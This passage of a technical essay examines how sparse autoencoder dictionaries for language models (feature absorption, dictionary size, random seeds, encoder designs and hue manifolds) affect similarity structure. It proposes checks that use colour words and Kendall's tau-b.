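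The same thing happens in real dictionaries. *Feature Hedging* describes adding one latent to an 8,192-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and then continuing training. The new latent responded to web-page code that loads style sheets. An existing latent for "rel", an attribute used in such code, lost more of the new latent's direction than any other existing latent did. So a latent can keep its label but change what it measures when the dictionary grows.

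They also added 64 latents at a time to dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents and measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. The shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero at every size. In another toy model, Bolik and colleagues compared the latents that were active for a pair of features with those active for each feature alone. The two sets matched poorly in small dictionaries and much better once the dictionary had about as many latents as there were true features. The number of features in a trained network is unknown, so an investigator can't choose a dictionary size to match it.

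### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

Matryoshka dictionaries, which have nested sets of latents, are the best-known remedy for absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ordinary dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including names. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent for female words still responded to the name.

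On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries needed one latent on average to represent each first letter, while ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries needed three. Meta-SAEs explained 42 percent of the variance in the Matryoshka directions, compared with 55 percent for BatchTopK, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents shared less information. Most quality measures for the Matryoshka dictionaries held steady or improved as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas those for other designs often got worse.

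A shared latent for red would improve a colour space considerably. Suppose red has a direction of length 1, and scarlet and crimson each add a component of length 0.3. These components are at right angles to red and to each other. The activations for scarlet and crimson are then 0.42 apart.

| Latents in use | Distance between the codes for scarlet and crimson |
|---|---|
| One latent for each shade | 1.48 |
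| A red latent, plus one for each shade's own component | 0.42 |
| A red latent only | 0 |

The middle row is what a Matryoshka dictionary should produce, and it matches the distance between the activations. But the design can also lead to the last row. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of features like this one, in which each member adds a component of length α to a shared direction. They assume a penalty of λ for every active latent. With k members present, one latent for each costs λk and leaves no error, while the shared latent alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

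λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With only one shade present, k is 1 and this never happens, so an ordinary dictionary would keep the shades apart. In a Matryoshka dictionary that already has the shared latent, adding the shade's own component increases the sparsity penalty by λ and reduces the reconstruction error by α². If their hypothesis is right, the dictionary drops the component whenever λ > α². With α = 0.3, a penalty above 0.09 would make scarlet and crimson identical. The smallest differences in hue, which Rosenthal's method relies on, would disappear first.

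Other evidence on Matryoshka dictionaries is also mixed. *Feature Hedging* argues that they reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner sets are very small dictionaries. Giving the inner sets less weight in training improved several scores, but no single weighting can balance the two problems for every feature. On a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured the average cosine between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary. Matryoshka dictionaries scored lowest of the four designs, with 0.31 at 20 active latents and 0.38 at 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK.

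*Tree SAE* (2026) and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) build in a hierarchy in other ways. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones left over. *Tree SAE* measures absorption and splitting with the same first-letter tests as Chanin and colleagues. Those tests have clear right answers, but a word either starts with a given letter or doesn't, while shades of colour differ by degree. A good score is therefore only modest evidence that a dictionary will preserve similarities between shades.

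### Whether splitting ever stops

Two results from 2026 suggest opposite effects of increasing dictionary size. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studied the original loss, which penalises the sum of the code's values. He proved that an optimal dictionary can't contain one feature that is active only when another is, as "labrador" is with "dog", unless their directions coincide. The dictionary has to split the general feature or let the specific one absorb it. With enough latents, splitting continues until every input has a latent pointing in its direction, and only inputs in the same direction share one. The codes of all other pairs of inputs would have a cosine of 0, as with the nine coloured shapes. No practical dictionary is large enough to reach this limit, but the penalty favours moving towards it.

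Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries can settle on stable features. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, with at most K active at once. They prove that if the strengths of these features vary freely enough, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K latents per input. This rules out the nine-latent solution, which works only because colour and shape never vary in strength. They also prove that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are atomic features will recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is right and no two features always occur together. With an adjustment, this also holds for general features and their more specific versions.

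They tested the theory with TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. General features that had split sometimes reappeared in larger dictionaries. For one of the two models, a latent for texts starting with "a" was active for 96 percent of texts starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24 percent in one with 2,048 latents, and 95 percent in the largest. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that excessive sparsity caused it.

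The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Under Dorrell's penalty, replacing two latents with one that points along their sum always lowers the loss. A TopK dictionary limits how many latents can be active, but using fewer than the limit doesn't lower the loss, so a high limit removes much of the pressure to combine features. This is a good reason to prefer such a dictionary for a quality space, and to vary sparsity along with size.

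The similarities may still not be stable. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, so matched directions can be about 45 degrees apart. The matched directions make up only about 2 percent of the largest dictionary, although they tend to be the more common ones. Their models produce one vector for a whole text, so the results may not apply to the layers inside a language model.

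### Scarlet and red

One could reply that there is no single correct size, just as "scarlet" and "red" can both correctly describe the same patch. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits their task.

This is a good defence of having several vocabularies, but it doesn't justify conflicting similarities. Scarlet is a small region within red in the same quality space. Someone who sorts colours coarsely may put scarlet and crimson together, and someone who sorts them finely will separate them, but both can agree that scarlet is closer to crimson than to turquoise. If a small dictionary preserves this order and a larger one makes all three colours equally dissimilar, the larger one has lost the similarity between scarlet and crimson.

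A change in dictionary size is harmless if it only adds detail. Two pairs that were equally similar may now differ in similarity, but if one pair was already more similar than the other, it should remain so. Sometimes a larger dictionary will reverse the order of two pairs because the smaller one had missed a feature. An investigator needs some way to distinguish such corrections from artefacts.

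### Running the check

The eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries that Leask and colleagues released are convenient for this check because they were trained on the same layer and differ in size by a factor of 128, while their average number of active latents stays between 35 and 44.

1. Choose about thirty colour words and put each at the end of the same sentence, such as "The wall was painted red". Record the layer's activation at the colour word.
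2. Encode the activations with each dictionary and compute a similarity matrix from each set of codes, using the same measure throughout. Thirty words give 435 pairs.
3. For every two dictionaries, go through all 94,395 ways of choosing two of those pairs. Count how often the dictionaries agree about which pair is more similar, how often they disagree, and how often only one of them gives a tie.
4. Do the same with the reconstructions in place of the codes, and compare each result with the raw activations.
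5. Repeat the check with different levels of sparsity, and report the closest pairs separately.

Ties matter because a dictionary can lose a lot of structure without reversing any comparison. The nine coloured shapes form 36 pairs, and the six-latent dictionary orders 324 of the 630 possible comparisons between those pairs. Suppose a seventh latent, for "blue square", absorbs both of the latents that a blue square used to activate.

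| Dictionary | Orderings kept | Orderings lost to ties | Ties turned into orderings | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven latents | 252 | 72 | 56 | 0 |
| Nine latents | 0 | 324 | 0 | 0 |

Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that accounts for ties, is 0.80 between the six-latent and seven-latent dictionaries. A statistic that ignores ties would show perfect agreement. For the nine-latent dictionary, tau-b is undefined because all its values are tied. Real codes seldom tie exactly, so the investigator should treat very small differences as ties and state the cutoff.

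The fourth step helps explain any changes. If the order changes between codes but stays the same between reconstructions, the dictionaries probably contain the same information but divide it differently, as in the coloured-shapes example. If the order also changes between reconstructions, one dictionary has probably captured differences that the other missed, and the raw activations show which is closer to the network's own state.

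Using a Matryoshka dictionary for this check takes less compute, because training it once provides nested sets of several sizes. But the sets share latents, so some of their agreement is guaranteed. Agreement between separately trained dictionaries is stronger evidence, as long as the investigator also knows how much two dictionaries of the same size differ when only the random seed changes.

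## Checking how the result changes with random seed and training method

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two dictionaries with the same size, design and training text can still contain different latents. An investigator has to measure this difference before attributing a change in similarities to dictionary size. The difference also matters because a network's quality space shouldn't depend on the autoencoder's starting weights.

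### Matching latents across seeds

Latents have no fixed order, so the first latent in one dictionary may not correspond to the first in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired latents across dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if it was paired with the same latent both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

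Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents were trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Only 42 percent of their latents passed this test. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 percent. When nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as more seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

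Many of the unshared latents make sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but an investigator can't find the seed-dependent ones just by looking for latents that seem meaningless.

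Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Peng and colleagues also found a decline with size, from 92 percent of directions matched between seeds at 512 latents to 54 percent at 32,768, although the larger dictionaries also had twice as many active latents. More active latents seem to reduce overlap too. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70m with three seeds. With 64 active latents, 64 percent of latents had a match in both other dictionaries. This fell to 56 percent with 128 and 3 percent with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting never became active, but only about 16 percent of those that did were stable. So a high limit on active latents, which reduces the pressure to merge colour with shape, can make the dictionary depend more on the seed.

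Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Two latents can also have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In practice, matches in direction and activity usually coincide. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activity of matched latents, and 0.03 or less for the second-best match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests whether matched latents have the same effect on the network's output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

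### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent might have no match because the other dictionary lacks part of what the network represents, or because it uses different directions for the same part. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 percent of them, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 percent. Around half the latents were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 percent.

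To measure how much each group contributes, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents hardly affected reconstruction, but removing the stable ones made it much worse. The effect on next-token predictions was similar. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

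This is only partly reassuring for a colour space. The tests average over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare shade would contribute almost nothing to the result, whether or not it was stable. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries after weighting each latent by its average squared value. The weakest latents held about 10 percent of the total weight but accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the disagreement between seeds. Fine distinctions between colours could easily depend on latents like these.

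Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the directions of unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for equally large sets of stable latents. The main dimensions of variation among one seed's unstable latents also accounted well for the variation among another's. Training with different seeds therefore seems to produce different axes within roughly the same subspace. That subspace still has about 450 to 500 dimensions, so it leaves much about the axes undetermined.

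A simulation shows how this could happen. The artificial data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found similar planes, but individual features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises in this way.

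Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours were more likely to reappear. They had expected crowded regions of a dictionary to be less stable, because there would be more room to rotate the directions. The two results are compatible, because close neighbours needn't lie in a low-dimensional space. For example, scarlet and crimson can both lie close to red while each differs from red along a dimension of its own.

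### What different axes do to distances

A quality space consists of similarities between inputs, so different latents matter only if they change those similarities. Suppose three colour patches, A, B and C, produce activations (4, 3), (0, 5) and (4, 7.5) in the same plane. Dictionaries trained with three different seeds each have two directions of length 1 in that plane.

| Seed | Directions | Code of A | Code of B | Code of C |
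|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (4, 7.5) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (7.7, 3.6) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 4.5) |

The similarities differ between the three dictionaries, even though all three reconstruct the patches exactly and both latents count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Between any two seeds, each latent has a partner with a cosine of at least 0.8 in both the encoder and the decoder.

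| Measure | Pair | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | A and B | 4.47 | 4.47 | 7.07 |
| Euclidean | A and C | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Euclidean | B and C | 4.72 | 4.72 | 5.02 |
| City-block | A and C | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| City-block | B and C | 6.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Jaccard | A and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard | B and C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Seeds 1 and 2 differ by a rotation, so they give the same Euclidean distances. But under both city-block distance and Jaccard overlap, the arbitrary choice of seed determines whether C is more like A or B.

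Euclidean distance between codes also changes with the seed. In seed 3's dictionary, the two directions overlap, and A and B, the closest pair for the other seeds, are the furthest apart. This dictionary is also the sparsest, with four active latents across the three patches instead of five, so training would tend to favour it. Weighting the codes by the decoder gives the same distances for all three seeds, but these are just the distances between the raw activations.

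Distances can also agree when no latents match. In four dimensions, for example, two sets of perpendicular directions can have cosines of only 0.5 or −0.5 with each other. If two dictionaries used these sets, no latent would have a match, but the Euclidean distances would agree for any inputs that both dictionaries can represent without negative values. So the 42 percent figure doesn't measure how much a quality space depends on the seed.

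No published study seems to compare whole similarity matrices over the same inputs across seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues come close, since they compare whole dictionaries and allow one latent to correspond to several, but they compare latents by when they are active rather than inputs by their codes. They also found that the same dictionaries can disagree more on some topics of text than on others, which suggests measuring seed dependence on the colour inputs themselves.

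### When the solution is unique

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. One condition concerns the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact codes with at most k active latents each. The argument is short. If codes c and c′ gave the same reconstruction, then

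D(c − c′) = 0

and c − c′ would have at most 2k nonzero entries. Unless the codes were identical, 2k or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

This makes the codes unique for a given dictionary. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistent features, explains that if the codes in the data are varied enough, the dictionary is also unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents.

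The simulation with 20 features in a plane fails this condition. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, but eight features were active at a time, which would require a spark above 16. The same problem would arise for colours. If a network represents thirty shades in a three-dimensional subspace, any four of their directions are dependent, and the condition guarantees unique codes only when one latent is active at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how a dictionary can capture a continuous family of concepts with a group of directions whose span contains it. Many different groups have the same span, so seed dependence should be especially likely for families of related qualities.

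Other guarantees have similar limits. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the realistic case in which the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that fits the data. Its guarantee requires each input to contain few features and the features to be nearly perpendicular, but the features for red and scarlet probably aren't. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one.

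It is unclear whether any of these results apply to dictionaries trained on real networks. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers don't know whether the learned directions overlap little enough for the results to hold. The usual encoder, which is one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, may also be too weak to find the codes the theory describes. Even if there is a unique best dictionary, training may not reach it, because the loss has many local minima.

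### What each design assumes

Seed dependence varies a lot between designs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The L1 design is by far the most stable, but it explains the least variance. Stability also doesn't guarantee good similarities. If training with every seed produces the same nine combined latents for the coloured shapes, the result is perfectly stable but still doesn't capture the resemblance between two blue shapes.

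How similar dictionaries are across seeds also depends on the training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used three objectives to train dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations were similar across seeds. Those trained only to preserve the network's output were quite different, which suggests that many sets of directions can produce the same output. Those trained to preserve both the output and the activations of later layers were again similar across seeds.

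*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that encoder designs differ not only in stability but also in what they assume about how the network arranges its concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to a single concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK latents compete, which suits concepts that point in different directions. TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

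Colour could easily violate the first assumption. If hues form a ring and saturation is distance from its centre, grey lies in the middle with colours all around it. No flat boundary separates grey from the rest, so no ReLU latent can respond to grey alone.

Hindupur and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with clusters of points in a plane, some of them too close to the origin for a flat boundary to separate from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a separable cluster perfectly but scored no more than 0.5 out of 1 on an inseparable one. They also computed the cosine similarity between the codes of every pair of points. The ReLU and JumpReLU codes made three different clusters look alike, and TopK did slightly better. SpaDE, a new design that activates latents according to how close an input is to certain reference points, kept the clusters apart. The differences in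 similarity came from the design alone, since the data were the same each time.

Clean separation can be a drawback. SpaDE's codes split one of the clusters in two, and a design that separates every group of inputs may remove the resemblance between neighbouring shades. Hindupur and colleagues wanted latents that each respond to one concept, which is a different goal from preserving similarities.

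In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of the variance within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. If plain colour patches vary along three dimensions and textured ones along fifty, no single k will suit both.

### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, make dictionaries more stable by restricting where their directions can go. They first group the training activations into 32,000 clusters and record the centres as the rows of a matrix C. With one latent per row, the dictionary is

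D = WC + Λ

The weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres and lies among the data. The matrix Λ allows small departures from these averages.

For DINOv2, this raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.54 with an ordinary TopK dictionary to 0.93, while the variance explained stayed at about 89 percent. The new dictionaries also did better on a test with known answers, which used images made up of several objects. The best latent for each object detected its presence with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for TopK. This improvement in accuracy is better evidence for the method than stability alone, because always using the same seed would also produce perfect agreement.

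The drawback is that the directions overlap more. Coherence, usually defined as the largest cosine between any two directions, rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The dictionary's stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions its directions mainly occupy, fell from 142 to 6. Fel and colleagues regard the lower rank as a sign of useful structure. For a quality space, however, the overlap is a problem because comparing codes directly ignores it. High overlap also takes the dictionary further from the conditions for a unique solution.

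Some of the agreement between runs may come from how the decoder is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so two runs that used the same centres would start with the same decoder. The method may not transfer easily to language models, because Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions when they tried it on text.

They had more success combining seeds. They pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was more stable. But some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, presumably because those directions improved reconstruction.

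### Comparing with random dictionaries

A dictionary can perform well without having learned much about the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights while the rest was trained. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, the language model's predictions were only modestly worse than with fully trained dictionaries. Dictionaries whose decoder directions could move slightly matched ordinary ReLU dictionaries and sometimes beat them. In a test that used five latents at a time to detect a property of the text, dictionaries with a frozen encoder or decoder scored 3 to 8 percent lower than fully trained ones.

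Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed. Checking stability therefore revealed a problem that was not visible in the description scores.

The stability of similarities is a weaker test than the stability of latents. Consider an encoder with random, normally distributed weights, no offsets and a ReLU. If the angle between two raw activations is θ, in radians, then with many latents the cosine similarity of their codes approaches

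(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Suppose an encoder has many ReLU latents with random Gaussian weights and no biases. The expected cosine similarity between its codes for two inputs depends only on the angle between their raw activations, and it falls steadily as the angle grows, from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.88 at 30, 0.61 at 60 and 0.32 at 90. Two such encoders with different seeds would share almost no latents but give nearly identical similarity matrices, and both would rank pairs of inputs in the same order as the raw cosines. The matrices would therefore pass a check for seed dependence without adding anything to the raw activations.

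### Running the seed check

An investigator can extend the check that uses thirty colour words by training five dictionaries at each size, each from a different seed, which gives ten pairs to compare per size. The dictionaries should differ in the order of their training data as well as in their starting weights because, as Lim and colleagues note, a shared order probably makes dictionaries from different seeds easier to match. Ready-made collections may not help. For example, every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose.

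The investigator then compares similarity matrices between seeds with Kendall's tau-b, as before. If dictionaries of different sizes disagree no more than two seeds of the same size do, there is no evidence that size made a difference. The investigator should also run this comparison on five random encoders and report how closely the trained and random codes each follow the raw similarities. High agreement between trained dictionaries is informative only if their similarities also differ from those produced by the random encoders.

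If the results differ moderately between seeds, the investigator can average the distances across seeds without matching any latents. To do this, the investigator joins the five codes for each input into one list. The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs is then the sum of the five squared distances, so effects peculiar to one seed count for less. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the seeds share, such as a ReLU encoder's inability to isolate grey, so the investigator should repeat the check with at least one other design.

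## Checking how continuous qualities such as hue are represented

Hue, brightness and pitch vary continuously, but each latent represents a single direction, and its value can't be negative. A single latent can represent how strongly red a patch is, but not hue itself, because hues form a circle with no zero point. A dictionary therefore has to divide the hues among several latents, and how it divides them affects which colours have similar codes.

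### Manifolds in language models

A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space along which a continuous property varies. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found several by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. A circle is a single feature under their definition because no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are independent or never occur together.

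They also tested whether the models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. In early layers, moving an activation to another day's place on the circle and replacing everything else in it with an average changed the output almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of 49 right, so finding such a shape doesn't show that a network uses it for a given task. Positions between the days on Mistral's circle also reflect time of day, with "very early" on Monday falling towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday.

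Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, which is the same kind of object as a quality space. They ask when distances in the network match distances in the feature. Suppose the feature's part of each activation has length 1, and that for two values a small distance d apart, the cosine is about 1 − ad². Then

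‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v) ≈ 2ad²

so each small step of size d has length √(2a)·d in activation space. If a is the same everywhere, the length of any path along the manifold is √(2a) times the length of the matching path through the feature's values. Straight-line distances between far-apart points needn't match at all, because the manifold may bend. This is close to a mathematical version of Rosenthal's method of chaining small steps.

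The theory fitted some examples better than others. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, path length didn't match the number of years between two dates. It matched very well (a correlation of 0.99) on a logarithmic scale that spreads recent years further apart, but Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the plain one failed. For colours, they used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector. The colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but they judged a match with distances around the wheel only "weakly plausible", even after removing pale colours and some outliers.

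### Colour in Llama 3.1 8B

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues, examines colour inside a language model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 prompts, each stating that a hex code (a six-character code for a screen colour) "is for the color", and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last word. The activations lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a further dimension.

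To test whether the surface affects the model's output, Bhalla and colleagues divided the hues into bins, found the average activation in each, and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. The probabilities of "red", "orange", "yellow" and other colour names changed smoothly and predictably. Smoothness is expected, since small changes to an activation usually have small effects. The more important result is that position on the surface influences which colour the model names. But the path passed through every bin's average in hue order, so the colour names could have come out in order even if the space between the averages meant little. The activations also come from just before the model names a colour, so their arrangement may partly reflect which names it is about to predict.

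### Eight latents around a hue circle

Suppose a network represents hue as a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary covers it with eight latents centred at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. Covering a manifold with latents that are each active on one stretch is called tiling. Each latent is 1 at its centre and falls linearly to zero 45 degrees to either side. The table compares the code for a hue of 0 degrees with the codes for other hues. The last column adds up the distances between successive codes, taken every 15 degrees.

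| Other hue | Cosine of codes | Direct distance | Chained distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 30° | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 0 | 1.25 | 1.89 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.41 | 5.66 |

As in the earlier code with one unit for every ten degrees of hue, all distant hues are equally unlike the starting hue. By direct distance, a hue 60 degrees away is closer than one 45 degrees away, because its code splits its strength between two latents. Similarity also depends on where the latents' centres are. Hues of 0 and 45 degrees have a cosine of 0, but hues of 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, which are just as far apart, have a cosine of 0.5. A different random seed could move the centres and swap these two values.

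A smaller dictionary has the same problem. Four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly if they form two pairs, with the latents in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The hues at 0, 90 and 180 degrees then each activate a different latent, so the cosine between the latent activations of any two of these hues is 0.

Chaining restores the order in both cases. Weighting the codes by the decoder also restores it, giving distances of 1.41 between points 90 degrees apart and 2 between points 180 degrees apart, but these are just the distances between the reconstructed activations.

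### What chaining assumes

The investigator needs a series of stimuli with no large gaps. If a network's only colour inputs had hues of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, no two codes would share a latent, so there would be no overlap to follow.

The stimuli must also differ only in hue. Suppose neighbouring stimuli differ by an extra 0.2 because of unrelated latents. With steps of 15 degrees, the chain from 0 to 180 degrees is 6.1 long instead of 5.7, which is tolerable. With steps of 1.5 degrees, it is about 25 long, and nearly all of that comes from the unrelated latents, so the result mostly reflects how many stimuli the investigator used. Rosenthal's method avoids this by counting only differences that the perceiver can detect. An investigator should therefore take the size of each step from the network's discriminations, not from the codes.

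Finally, distant stimuli mustn't have codes that are close together, because the shortest chain would then jump between them. Modell and colleagues estimated path lengths by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours, and warn that a single false link can cause enormous errors. They often had to remove such links by hand. In dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found latents that became active every ten years, for years with the same last digit. A chain based on shared latents could go straight from 1913 to 1923. This might be a fault of the dictionary, or the model may treat years with the same last digit as alike. For hue, an investigator who already knows the order of the stimuli can forbid such jumps, but the resulting order is then partly an assumption.

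### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and the same group is active at every point.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions are seldom active together.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping regions represent the manifold redundantly, and no small group accounts for all of it.

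One analysis models each activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. It proves that an idealised encoder will capture a manifold if a group of latents spans the right space, the dictionary's directions overlap little enough, and reconstruction is accurate. A real, one-step encoder may fail to capture the manifold even under these conditions.

To see which outcome training produces, they built artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each data point combined four of them. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active at a time. Then they checked how well a group of latents could reconstruct a manifold's contribution if the group had no more latents than the manifold had dimensions.

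The best results came with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, the dictionary became diluted. Even the best result can't fully capture the manifolds. Each occupies one to four dimensions, so four of them typically have about ten in total, which is more than four active latents can span.

The researchers then trained dictionaries on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with five designs: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Most had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For colours, days, temperatures and other properties, they added latents to a group one at a time and measured how much of each property's manifold the group reconstructed. Reconstruction levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. On average, the dictionaries spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents.

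Bhalla and colleagues argue that if a dictionary reconstructs activations well, its codes must preserve a manifold's geometry. The decoder can then recover that geometry, but comparing codes directly may still miss it, as on the hue circle. They also found that individual latents matched poorly between dictionaries, while the codes for inputs from a single manifold aligned strongly. This is encouraging given how much latents vary with the random seed, but aligned codes could still make all distant hues equally dissimilar.

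### Putting the latents back together

If a dictionary spreads hue over many latents, an investigator might first find the latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They record only whether each latent is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1), and fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

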